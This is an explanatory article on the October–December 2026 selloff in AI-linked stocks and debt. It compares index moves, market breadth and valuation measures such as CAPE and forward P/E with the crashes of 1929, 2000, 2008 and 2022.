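# The October 2026 AI selloff compared with the crashes of 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022

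## What happened to AI stocks and debt in autumn 2026?

In autumn 2026, the prices of shares and bonds tied to artificial intelligence fell, especially those of chipmakers and of companies that build and rent out data centers. The selloff began in mid-October, a few days after the US stock market reached a record high, and grew much larger in November. Analysts and investors explained it by comparing it with the crashes of 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022. Some also used the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, the idea that prices can change the business conditions they are meant to reflect.

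The boom before the selloff had lasted almost four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists some of the many scares it survived: the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025, then the "circular" deals in which AI companies fund one another. Each time, share prices recovered and rose to new records. UBS expected the world to put $900 billion of capital spending into AI in 2026, 84% more than the year before, and a growing part of the money was borrowed.

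### The indexes and the terms

A share index is a number that tracks the combined price of a group of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and weights each by its market value, so a few very large companies can outweigh hundreds of smaller ones. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth almost $6 trillion at the start of October. The Dow Jones Industrial Average covers only 30 large companies and is less weighted toward technology.

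The Nasdaq Composite includes nearly all the stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, several thousand in total, and technology companies make up most of its weight. The Nasdaq-100 includes only the exchange's 100 or so largest non-financial companies. The two are easy to confuse because their levels were close in late October, with the Composite near 26,000 and the Nasdaq-100 near 29,000. The PHLX Semiconductor index covers only about 30 chip companies, so it most directly reflects what investors thought of AI hardware.

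A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. The high can be either the all-time high or the highest price of the past 52 weeks, and the choice matters a great deal for a share that peaked years ago. For the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite in this period, the high is the all-time record close of October 6.

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. If a bond pays $5 a year and its price drops from $100 to $80, a new buyer earns 6.25% a year instead of 5%. So when the yield on a company's bonds rises, the bonds are worth less to the people who already hold them, and the company has to pay a higher interest rate the next time it borrows.

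Hyperscalers and neoclouds do most of the building. Hyperscalers are giant cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, with large profits from older businesses. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. According to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026), neoclouds suffered most in October because they were paying for much of their expansion with debt.

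### October: a narrow fall

On October 6 the S&P 500 closed at 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at 27,599.79, both records, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that day, but UBS's head of equities was already warning clients that fewer stocks were driving the rally.

Chip shares fell first. The PHLX index fell on each of the eight trading days after the record, a losing run that ended on October 19. According to 鲍's *似曾相识？*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, CoreWeave had lost 37.4% since September 8, and the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk had lost 25.8% and 23.8%. The report counts from that date because the hedge-fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner was buying these shares in early September, so the figures do not measure falls from a high. AMD, a chip designer whose shares Aschenbrenner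 had also bought, gained 9.1% over the same weeks.

The main indexes followed on October 14, when the S&P 500 fell 1.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.9% after a report of faster inflation. The drop on Friday, October 16, set off most of the historical comparisons. The S&P 500 lost another 1.1%, to 7,659.44, and the Nasdaq Composite 2.1%, to 26,140.03, according to the Associated Press's closing figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). It was the worst week since June for both indexes, but the S&P 500 was still only 2% below its record.

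Share prices rebounded on Monday, October 19. The PHLX index rose 1.6%, the S&P 500 about 0.4% and the Nasdaq Composite about 1.1%. Goldman Sachs had advised clients to buy CoreWeave that morning, though it also cut its price target for the stock from $139 to $106. CoreWeave rose as much as 7.4% during the day but closed slightly down. A UBS trader quoted by 鲍 thought the previous week looked like hedge funds closing crowded positions, with little change in the underlying businesses. That fits with the hardest-hit shares rebounding most, but it doesn't explain why CoreWeave, the hardest hit of all, failed to hold its gain.

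The rebound was short. On October 22 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6% and the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, while most US stocks rose, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). An index can fall while most of its members rise only if the biggest ones fall hard, so this is the clearest evidence that the October selling was about AI. Further evidence is that the Dow gained 0.7% in the week to October 16, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5%.

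24/7 Wall St.'s *How Far Each Major Asset Has Fallen From Its All-Time High* (2026) reproduces a list by the investor Charlie Bilello showing that by Sunday, October 25, the S&P 500 was 3% below its all-time high, Nvidia 13% and Meta 19%. Apple was down 1%. The 3% figure slightly overstates the S&P 500's decline, since the index stood at about 7,640, or 2.3% below its record close.

Some of the declines on the same list are hard to attribute to AI. Netflix was 51% below its high, and gold was 29% below. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, also fell 3% in one week in mid-October. But the heavy selling that moved the main indexes was in chipmakers and other large technology companies, and the trouble in the bond market centered on the weaker AI borrowers. CoreWeave's bonds, for example, fell to prices that usually signal financial distress.

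### November: a broad one

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 midterm elections. The next day the Dow rose more than 1,500 points, its best day since April 2025, but chip and data-center shares fell. On November 5 they fell much further and pulled the rest of the market down. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1,421 points, or 5.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. That left the index at about 24,315, in a correction at 11.9% below its record. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

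Investors feared that the new Congress and several newly elected governors would restrict the building of data centers. It is hard to know how much of the fall this explains. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that the day's coverage also cited high share prices, and that nobody had shown that the election was the only cause. Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, had published a weak forecast the evening before. Neoclouds fell most, with CoreWeave down 14% and its rival Iren down 19%, while shares in makers of household staples rose, according to a CNBC report from that morning, *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points* (Conlon, Leask and colleagues, 2026).

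Stocks then partly recovered. By Friday, November 13, the Nasdaq Composite was back at 25,136, about 3% above its November 5 level, and the S&P 500, at 7,562, was only 3.3% below its record. Someone looking only at the S&P 500 could still have made the point of Bilello's October list that day. But the index had already started falling on November 12, and it fell for seven trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since the start of the pandemic in 2020.

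The following week was the worst of the episode, and many of its events had no parallel in October. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive that month amid a personal scandal that brought closer scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators. The company then reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, but its shares kept falling. They lost 23% over the week, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). On Friday, November 20, alone, they fell 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public the same week, on November 19.

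The selling also spread beyond AI. More than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell on November 19, whereas most stocks had risen on October 22, according to Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On November 20 the S&P 500 dropped 3.7% to close at 6,910.39, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.3% to 22,617.73 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The S&P 500 was now in a correction, more than 10% below its all-time high (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite was 18.1% below its own high and would have entered a bear market with a close below about 22,080.

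The Nasdaq Composite lost 10% over the week. Croucher, writing in Newsweek on November 23, called this the steepest weekly drop of "the Nasdaq" since 2020, but IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) makes that claim for the Nasdaq-100. For the Composite, Troise and Veiga put the loss just short of its worst since March 2020, and Xinhua called it the worst since early April 2025, when the US trade war was shaking markets. The Composite had therefore had a week about as bad only a year and a half earlier, and it went on to set records afterward.

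Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and AI shares jumped. The market remained volatile. On November 25 the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during the day but closed only 0.3% lower. It gained 5.6% for the week ending Friday, November 27, its best week in more than a year. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on course for their worst November since 2008.

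AI stocks fell sharply again in early December, as they had in October. On December 4, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4%, to 24,186.78, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, to 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). News came out that day that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target. Nvidia lost 7.8%. With an hour of trading left, more S&P 500 stocks were up than down, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite was still up about 4% for the year.

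The table sets the main closes against the records of October 6.

| Date (2026) | Event | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record closes | 7,819 | – | 27,600 | – |
| October 16 | Fall on worries about AI debt | 7,659 | 2.0% | 26,140 | 5.3% |
| October 19 | Rebound | 7,691 | 1.6% | 26,431 | 4.2% |
| October 22 | AI shares fall, most others rise | 7,663 | 2.0% | 26,009 | 5.8% |
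| November 5 | Fall after the midterm elections | down 4.4% on the day | – | about 24,315 | 11.9% |
| November 13 | After the partial recovery | 7,562 | 3.3% | 25,136 | 8.9% |
| November 20 | End of the worst week | 6,910 | 11.6% | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| November 27 | End of the best week in over a year | 7,298 | 6.7% | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| December 4 | Fall on OpenAI's revenue | 7,297 | 6.7% | 24,187 | 12.4% |

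People interpreted these numbers differently depending on which of four earlier crashes they had in mind. The comparison with 1929 is about investors who buy shares with borrowed money and have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. People who cited 2000 argued that AI companies, like the internet companies of that time, had come to cost far more than their profits could justify, and that they were building capacity ahead of demand, as the telephone and cable companies had. Those who cited 2008 worried that losses on the debt behind the data centers could spread to banks and funds that own no AI shares. The comparison with 2022 could hold without a bubble or a banking crisis. That year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates quickly, and the shares that fell hardest were those whose price depended on profits many years away.

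## What did it mean that 84% of stocks were 10% below their highs?

In mid-October, several news outlets reported that most large US companies were trading well below their highest share prices, even though the S&P 500 was close to its record. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Nears Record as 84% of Members Remain Below Their Peaks* (2026), published on October 18, gave the fullest count. About 84% of the index's members were at least 10% below their peaks, 59% were at least 20% below, some 41% were more than 30% below, and 17% were more than 50% below. The index was about 2% below its record.

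Figures like these measure market breadth, the share of stocks that rise or fall with the market. Investors call breadth narrow when a few stocks account for most of the gains. If the terms used for indexes also apply to single stocks, 84% of S&P 500 stocks were in a correction and 59% were in a bear market, so many people concluded that the market was much weaker than it looked.

### Two counts of the same stocks

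EconoTimes did not say who made the count or which day's prices it used, though a 2% gap fits the close of Friday, October 16. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, wrote on October 23 that "nearly 60%" of the index was in a bear market, which looks like the same count. *For the first time in history* (Mark, 2026) reproduced that post, and there is no source in its text either.

International Business Times' *The S&P 500 Is Up More Than 10% This Year* (2026) reported a much lower figure than 59%. It cited a MarketWatch analysis, published on October 16, that found 191 stocks, or 38% of the index, at least 20% below their highs. MarketWatch used each stock's highest price of the past 52 weeks, while EconoTimes used its "individual" peak, which seems to mean its highest price ever.

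Measuring from the all-time high or the 52-week high can change the result for a single company. Suppose a stock reached $200 in 2021, peaked at $110 in the past year and now trades at $100. It is 50% below its all-time high, far more than the 20% fall that usually defines a bear market, but only 9% below its 52-week high, which is less than the 10% fall that defines a correction.

The difference between all-time highs and 52-week highs can explain the whole gap between the counts. If a stock is 20% below its all-time high but not 20% below its 52-week high, it must have peaked more than a year ago. About 100 companies would have to fit that description (59% of 500 is 295, and 295 minus 191 is 104), which is plausible for an index with so many old companies. Taking the counts a day or two apart could not explain the gap, because the S&P 500 lost only a little over 1% on October 16, far too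 little to push another 100 stocks past the 20% line.

Another figure supports this reading. By October 21 the middle stock in the index was about 15% below its peak, according to EconoTimes' *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak* (2026). But if 59% of stocks were at least 20% below their peaks, the middle one had to be at least 20% below too. The 15% figure fits the 52-week count, so EconoTimes had probably used "peak" in two different senses within ten days.

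Hindustan Times' *Why are 54% of US stocks down 20%* (2026) reported on October 12 that Morgan Stanley had counted 54% of US stocks as down 20%. The count apparently covers the 3,000 or so companies in the Russell 3000 index. If Morgan Stanley measured from 52-week highs, as it had in March, smaller companies had done considerably worse than the members of the S&P 500.

### How the index stayed near its record

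The S&P 500 can hold up while most of its members fall because the biggest companies make up so much of its value. In a hypothetical index of 500 companies, ten make up 40% of the total value. If those ten rise 20%, they add 8% to the index (0.40 × 20). If the other 490 fall 15%, they take away 9% (0.60 × 15). The index falls 1%, although 98% of its members are in a correction. An equal-weighted version, in which every company counts the same, would fall 14.3%.

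The real index was about this concentrated. The fund manager State Street put the concentration of the S&P 500 at 38.44% on October 20, according to EconoTimes. That figure is apparently the combined weight of the ten largest companies.

Ten stocks also accounted for about 70% of the index's rise after March 30, according to EconoTimes. If every stock had risen at the same rate, the ten would have contributed only in proportion to their share of the index's value. If that share was 35% in March, the ten rose about four times as fast as the other 490 combined. But EconoTimes doesn't name the ten, and if someone picked them afterward because they had contributed most, their contribution would look large in any rally.

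J.P. Morgan Asset Management's estimate avoids some of that problem because it covers a whole industry over a longer period. The firm estimated that 42 AI-related stocks had produced 60% to 80% of the index's price gains since January 2024, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Sits Near Record* (2026).

All this explains how the index reached its record. By late October, though, most of the giants had large losses too, so a few giants at record prices could not have been masking losses in other stocks. Charlie Bilello's October list in 24/7 Wall St. showed Amazon 14%, Google 22% and Tesla 26% below their all-time highs, with Nvidia and Meta also well below theirs. Apple and Microsoft were within 5% of their highs.

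The index stayed high partly because its members had peaked at different times. If two companies have the same number of shares, and one rises from $80 to $100 a share while the other falls from $100 to $80, their combined value doesn't change, but the second is now 20% below its peak. With 500 companies rising and falling at different times, many will be well below their highs on any given day, even when the index sets a record. This would happen even if no company were much bigger than the rest.

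In October, some companies' shares rose while others fell. Over the four weeks to October 30, the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose 4.4% while the standard index fell 1.1%, according to figures from the trading firm IG in EconoTimes. The average member of the index therefore gained value as the AI selloff began, so most of the losses behind the 84% figure must have come earlier.

The 84% figure predates the AI selloff, so it doesn't measure the selloff's damage. Other figures also show that many stocks were already weak. On October 2, 75% of S&P 500 stocks were below their 50-day moving average, the average of their last 50 closing prices, according to a post by the Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 nears an all-time high* (2026). A jump in bond yields in September had hurt utilities, homebuilders, real-estate companies and small companies, Goldman Sachs' Tony Pasquariello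 told clients in a note described in MarketWatch's *The S&P 500 is facing rate chaos and narrow breadth* (2026).

### Was 84% unusual?

84% is extreme only if the usual figure is much lower, and EconoTimes gave no long-run average for comparison. Most of the time, most stocks aren't close to their highest price, though people tend to assume that healthy ones are.

A rough calculation shows why. In the standard random-walk model of share prices, the long-run chance that a stock is at least a fraction *d* below its all-time high is (1 − *d*)^(2*m*/*s*²), where *m* is the average yearly growth of the logarithm of the price and *s* is its yearly volatility, or typical swing. For a large company, growth of 6% and volatility of 30% are plausible. The exponent is then 0.12 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.33, and the chance of being at least 10% below the peak is 0.9^1.33, or about 87%.

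The model almost certainly overstates the share of stocks that are normally at least 10% below their highs. It puts 40% of stocks at less than half their peak price, but the October count found 17%, partly because companies that shrink a lot drop out of the S&P 500. More stocks than usual should also be near their highs when the index is near its own. Still, 84% may not be far above normal, because the count measures from all-time highs.

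Counts of stocks below their 52-week highs are better for comparing dates because they exclude losses from peaks more than a year old. The table compares the October counts with several earlier ones.

| Date | Type of high | Stocks at least 10% below | Stocks at least 20% below | S&P 500 below its high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 52-week | more than 75% | – | almost 10% |
| March 2026 | 52-week | – | 42% | 4% |
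| July 2026 | 52-week | more than 50% | 32% | 2.5% |
| Mid-October 2026 (MarketWatch) | 52-week | – | 38% | 1–2% |
| Mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | apparently all-time | 84% | 59% | about 2% |

More stocks were down 20% in March than in October, so October was not the worst month of 2026 by this measure. The March figures are Morgan Stanley's, from *S&P 500: The Bear Market Hiding Beneath the Calm Surface* (2026) on Investing.com. Software companies were hit hardest that month, with 97% of them down at least 20%, while no energy company was down that much. The July figures come from Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026), an investment firm's newsletter.

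The small fall in the index was more unusual than the number of stocks that had fallen. When three-quarters of S&P 500 stocks were in a correction in October 2018, the index had only just avoided one itself (Goepfert, 2018, *Stocks, Sectors In Correction; Nasdaq's Bad Day; S&P Negative YTD*). In *More and more stocks are entering a bear market*, Christians (2023) counted the sectors in which most stocks were at least 20% below their 52-week highs. When the count reached six out of nine, the index was usually about 13% below its high. In October 2023 it was only 7.95% below, the smallest fall in that record. In March 2026, 42% of stocks were down 20% while the index was down just 4%. The gap between the fall in the index and the falls in its stocks had been widening for years before the AI selloff.

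The Kobeissi Letter went further in a post that called October "the first time in history" that nearly 60% of the index was in a bear market with the index 3% from a record. The 60% figure can be right only if it is measured from all-time highs, because the share measured from 52-week highs was 38%. The text of the post gives no earlier figures, so it is hard to know whether this was a first even by that measure. The claim leaves out 1929, because the S&P 500 has had 500 members only since 1957. It is also easier to find a first by combining two exact numbers, such as 60% and 3%, than by showing that breadth had never been so narrow.

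Kobeissi also called the situation "a historic opportunity". The idea that widespread losses come before a rebound has some support. Advisor Perspectives (2026) lists six times since 2000 when at least 40% of S&P 500 stocks were in bear markets, the index was below its 200-day average, and two momentum indicators suggested that selling had gone too far. These were October 2002, March 2009, February 2016, December 2018, March 2020 and October 2022, and the market hit a major low in each month.

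But the list seems to include only the signals that worked. All three conditions almost certainly held in October 2008 too, and the index then fell by about another quarter. The listed episodes also came after large falls in the index, whereas in October 2026 it was close to a record high. It fell a further 9.6% between October 23 and November 20. On December 4 it was still 4.5% below its level when the post appeared, though six weeks is a short time to judge an investment.

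### Breadth before the peaks of 1929, 1973, 2000, 2007 and 2022

For earlier crashes, analysts mostly use the advance–decline line. Each day they subtract the number of New York Stock Exchange stocks that fell from the number that rose, and add the result to a running total. Every company counts equally, so the line can fall while the largest companies push an index up.

The line turned down before all five peaks, but how long before varied widely. It began falling in 1928, well before the peak of September 1929. It had been falling for many months before the peak of January 1973, while investors crowded into the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large growth companies that included Xerox and Polaroid. It turned down in April 1998, almost two years before the peak of March 2000, and someone who sold then would have missed a further gain of about 36% in the S&P 500. The line peaked four months before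 the index in 2007, and about two months before it in the winter of 2021–22.

These cases make narrow breadth look like a common feature of market tops. They can't show whether October 2026 was worse, because the advance–decline line adds up daily rises and falls, while the 84% figure measures distance from a peak. A stock that has been recovering for a year can be as far below its high as one that is still falling. The cases also include only known crashes, so they leave out every time breadth narrowed and no crash followed.

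October 2026 was more like the period after the 2000 peak. Technology shares fell that year while many cheaper, duller companies recovered. Including dividends, the equal-weighted S&P 500 gained almost 10% in 2000, while the standard index lost about 9%. October 2026 had the same split on a much smaller scale. In 2008, by contrast, nearly everything fell together.

### The reply: narrow markets had become normal

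Balchunas pointed out in early October that three-quarters of stocks were below their 50-day average, but did not treat this as a warning. The post in 24/7 Wall St. calls record highs with so little breadth "historically rare but increasingly normal". Balchunas suggested this was because the ten biggest companies had bought about a thousand others over the years. On that view, a fund that owns just those ten companies is more diversified than it sounds, because each contains many businesses.

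Pasquariello made a similar argument on October 5. Pessimists had complained about narrow breadth throughout the four-year bull market, according to MarketWatch, and the market had risen anyway. Pasquariello expected third-quarter earnings per share to grow 27%, with most of the growth coming from technology and energy companies and much of it from just Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron. If a few companies earn most of the new profit, it isn't surprising that their shares produce most of the gains. J.P. Morgan's 42 AI stocks also fit this pattern, accounting for 60% to 80% of both the index's earnings growth and its price gains.

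These are good reasons not to sell merely because breadth is narrow, but they don't make a concentrated index safe. If the index depends on the profits of a few companies, bad news about them can pull it down even when the other 490 are doing well. In the earlier example, if the ten giants fall 10% and the other 490 gain 2%, the index loses 2.8%.

For a while, the S&P 500 fell on days when more of its stocks rose than fell. This happened on October 22 and again on the morning of November 13, when the index was down 1%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Down 1% With Positive Breadth* (2026) reproduced a post in which the research firm Bespoke joked that "of course" breadth was positive, and added that it had become more surprising to see most stocks rise on a day when the index rose a lot. An investor who owned equal amounts of all 500 companies had up to then avoided much of the damage.

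That protection failed on November 19, when nearly the whole index fell. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by the next day the Dow, like the S&P 500, was more than 10% below its record. Breadth had not been useful for predicting when this would happen. It was narrow in March, before a rally began at the end of the month. It was also narrow in July, ten weeks before the October record, and in October, a month before the worst week of the selloff.

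## How expensive were stocks compared with earlier peaks?

Stocks looked expensive in October 2026 by one common measure but not by another. The S&P 500 traded at about 41 times its average yearly earnings over the previous decade, a level it had otherwise reached only during the dot-com boom. But it traded at about 19 times the earnings analysts expected for the coming year, which was close to normal for the previous decade.

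### How the measures work

The price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, is a share's price divided by a year's earnings per share. If a share costs $100 and the company earned $5 a share, the P/E is 20. The trailing P/E uses the past 12 months' earnings, and the forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts for the next 12.

A single year can mislead. In spring 2009 share prices were near their lowest in over a decade, but the recession had wiped out so much profit that the S&P 500's trailing P/E rose above 100. The economist Robert Shiller, of Yale University, gets around this with the cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE:

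CAPE = P ÷ [(E₁ + E₂ + … + E₁₀) ÷ 10]

P is the current price, and each E is the earnings per share for one of the past ten years, converted to today's dollars. If consumer prices have risen by a third since a given year, $90 of earnings from that year counts as $120. Shiller's monthly figures go back to 1871.

Some investors instead compare the total value of US shares with gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output. This ratio needs no earnings figures, but it also rises when American companies earn more abroad or when private companies go public.

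P/E and CAPE can move very differently. Suppose a share costs $2,000 and the company has earned $100 a share in each of the past ten years, so both ratios are 20. The next year it earns $152 and the price stays the same. The P/E falls 34%, to 13.2 (2,000 ÷ 152). CAPE falls only about 5%, to 19.0, because nine of the ten years in its average are still at $100 and the average rises only to $105.20. The P/E is the better guide if the company goes on earning $152, but CAPE is better if earnings fall back to $100.

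### Prices at five peaks

| Peak | CAPE | Forward P/E | Share value relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | 33 | – | about 85% |
| Early 2000 | 43 | about 25 | about 140% |
| October 2007 | 27 | about 15 | about 110% |
| Turn of 2022 | 38 | about 21 | about 200% |
| October 2026 | about 41 | about 19 | above 220% |

The CAPE figures up to 2022 come from Shiller's data. YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller CAPE Ratio*, which reproduces the series, gives 38.58 for November 2021 and 38.30 for December. The October 2026 figure is an estimate based on the August CAPE, which was about 42 according to Findependence Hub's *Connectively experts on elevated CAPE ratio*. The index spent most of October slightly below its level at the end of August.

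Nobody collected analysts' forecasts systematically in 1929, so there is no forward P/E for that peak. For October 2026, the nearest readings from the data company FactSet are 19.5 on September 4 (*Earnings Insight*, 2026) and 17.7 on November 5. The index was about 7% higher at its October record than on November 5, which implies a ratio of about 19 at the record.

The ratios of stock market value to GDP are rougher because published figures include different sets of shares. The ratio was about 220% in autumn 2025, and share prices then rose faster than the economy grew.

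Dividing CAPE by the forward P/E shows how far expected earnings exceed the average of the past ten years. Analysts expected earnings of 1.7 or 1.8 times that average in 2000, 2007 and 2022, and about 2.2 times in October 2026. If they had expected only 1.8 times in October 2026, the forward P/E would have been about 23, compared with 21 in early 2022. So the S&P 500 looked reasonably priced only to investors who expected profits to stay unusually far above their past level.

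Many investors did believe it, because profits had been growing quickly. Yardeni Research calculated that by October 21 expected earnings had risen 31% since the start of the year and the S&P 500 had risen 13.3%, so the forward P/E had fallen 13.5% (EconoTimes, *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls*, 2026). After the November 5 drop the ratio was at its lowest since November 2023, below its ten-year average of 19.1 and almost equal to its 15-year average of 17.6 (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7*, 2026). Yardeni's *US MARKETS CALL* (2026) described the fall as a buying opportunity in an "earnings-led bull market" and kept a year-end target of 7,900. The index recovered at first, to 7,592 on November 12 (Morningstar, *S&P 500 Falls 0.35% to 7592.40*, 2026), but by November 20 it had fallen to 6,910, well below its level after the November 5 drop.

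A low forward P/E can be misleading if earnings forecasts are too high. The S&P 500 looked cheap in October 2007, at about 15 times expected earnings, and the ratio stayed below 20 from April 2002 until 2020, according to FactSet data reported by Axios (2020). But in 2008 companies earned only about half of what analysts had forecast.

### Where the 52% earnings growth came from

FactSet reported that S&P 500 earnings grew 52% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, when 97% of companies had published results (Butters, 2026, *Earnings Insight*). This was the fastest growth since the pandemic recovery in 2021. At the end of June, analysts had expected 23.1%.

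Two companies produced most of the surprise. Alphabet's earnings included a pre-tax gain of $98 billion, mainly on shares it had not sold. Amazon's included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, which was still private. FactSet counted the gains because most analysts who forecast these two companies' earnings include them in profit.

According to Butters, Alphabet and Amazon accounted for about 67% of the increase in total earnings over the June forecast. That increase added 28.9 percentage points to the growth rate, so the two companies contributed about 19 of the 52 points of growth, nearly all from investment gains. Without those gains, growth would have been about 33%.

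Other estimates are similar. Leaving out Alphabet and Amazon altogether gives 33.8%. The data company LSEG's adjusted figure was 34.5%, according to 东方财富网's *标普500指数成分股第二季度盈利预计同比增长34.5%* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence's was 31%, according to Wallstreetcn.

Private AI companies accounted for somewhere between about 7 and 19 points of the growth. Amazon's gain alone was worth about 7 points. The rest is unclear because Butters doesn't divide Alphabet's gain by company, and Alphabet has owned shares in the rocket company SpaceX as well as Anthropic. First-quarter results suggest that the AI share was large. LSEG's *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)* (Dhillon, 2026) reported that Alphabet and Amazon gained $53 billion on their Anthropic stakes in those three months. The gains made up 48% of Alphabet's pre-tax income and 39% of Amazon's.

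These gains came from investors putting a higher price on Anthropic, and they made the index look cheaper relative to its past earnings. If that price fell, the same accounting would produce losses.

Some of the other growth might not last either. Energy companies earned 146% more than a year before, partly because the oil price was 45% higher, and chip companies earned 142% more. But earnings grew in ten of the 11 sectors, and companies outside the "Magnificent Seven", a group of technology giants that includes Alphabet and Amazon, earned 31.8% more. Even without Alphabet and Amazon, companies kept 15.1% of revenue as profit, the highest margin since FactSet's records began in 2009.

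In late August, analysts expected earnings to grow 31.2% in 2026 and 14.4% in 2027. Even an investor who discounted the 52% figure had good reason to think profits were growing very fast.

### "Only the second time in 155 years"

Several October headlines said that the market's CAPE had reached a particular level for only the second or third time in about 155 years. Shiller's data go back that far, and the count depends on which level the writer chose.

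The most popular threshold was 40. CAPE passed it in early 1999 and, apart from one brief dip, stayed above it until October 2000, according to an article republished by Webull, a trading platform. It next passed 40 in June 2026. CAPE has exceeded 30 in at least five periods: 1929, the years around 2000, 2017–18, 2020–22, and the years since 2023. It exceeded 35 in three of them, but not in 1929 or 2017–18. It exceeded 43 only during the dot-com boom, not in October 2026.

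Even the number of times CAPE has reached 40 is disputable. Fortune (2021) calculated that it reached 40.13 during trading on November 5, 2021, which would make 2026 the third time. Shiller's figure for that month is 38.58. His monthly series uses an average of daily prices, but the index was close to 4,700 for most of that November, so the price explains little of the gap. Most of it probably came from earnings, since Fortune used a ten-year average of just over $117 a share, while the monthly figure implies about $121. Fortune's average was presumably lower because its data did not yet include companies' latest results.

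The October 2026 figure could fall in the same way. Earnings had again been growing quickly, and a revision of the same proportion would lower a CAPE of 41 to about 39.4, putting the market below 40 that month.

The CAPE had risen above 40 only once before in 155 years. Stocks crashed afterward, but one case isn't enough to tell how often a CAPE that high leads to a crash.

### Does CAPE mislead?

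Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, made the best-known case that CAPE exaggerates how expensive stocks are. He argued in 2016 that accounting rules had changed what "earnings" meant. Companies had to write down many assets as soon as the assets lost value, but often could not record a gain until they sold them. In 2008, huge write-downs at a few banks and insurers pulled down the earnings of the whole index, which made CAPE too high for the next ten years. Siegel preferred the profits in the government's national accounts, which leave out such write-downs.

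This objection was much weaker by 2026. The losses of 2008 had dropped out of the ten-year average years earlier, though the average still included the poor earnings of the 2020 pandemic. Accounting rules also now often raised earnings rather than lowering them. Since 2018, US companies have had to count as profit many gains on shares they own but have not sold, which is why Alphabet's and Amazon's gains raised earnings so much. These gains reduced CAPE only slightly, because a single quarter is one-fortieth of the average.

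Companies also now return more cash through share buybacks and less through dividends. Buybacks reduce the number of shares, so earnings per share grow faster and their ten-year average falls further behind current earnings. Shiller publishes a version of CAPE that corrects for this, and its highest values are also from the dot-com boom.

The changing mix of companies is a better argument for 2026's high valuations. Railroads and steelmakers dominated the early decades of Shiller's data. Technology companies needed less equipment for each dollar of profit, at least until they began building data centers, and investors can reasonably pay more for profits that grow faster. The investment firms quoted by Fortune (2024) said such changes had made CAPE much less useful. Since the early 1990s, CAPE had been below its long-run average for only a few months, after the 2008 crash, so an investor who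 waited for it to return to that average would have missed most of three decades of gains.

Shiller replies that even several good years don't prove that profits have permanently risen. Investors in 1929 and 2000 also had plausible reasons to think that a new economy had made old prices irrelevant. Shiller presents CAPE as a guide to returns over the next ten years or more, not as a way to predict when a fall will begin.

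The two sides therefore disagree mostly about profit margins. In the second quarter of 2026, the S&P 500's margin was 15.1% without Alphabet and Amazon, while the five-year average for the whole index was 12.4%. If margins stay near 15%, earnings from 2016 are a poor guide to future earnings, and the ratio of 41 overstates how expensive stocks were. If competition or the cost of data centers pushes margins back to 12.4%, earnings will fall by almost a fifth on the same sales, and the forward P/E of 19 made stocks look cheaper than they were.

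### Shares compared with bonds

High share prices are easier to defend when bonds pay very little. Shiller's excess CAPE yield takes this into account. It is average earnings as a percentage of the share price (100 divided by CAPE), minus the real yield on ten-year US government bonds, which is their yield minus average inflation over the past ten years. A higher result means that shares offer more compared with bonds.

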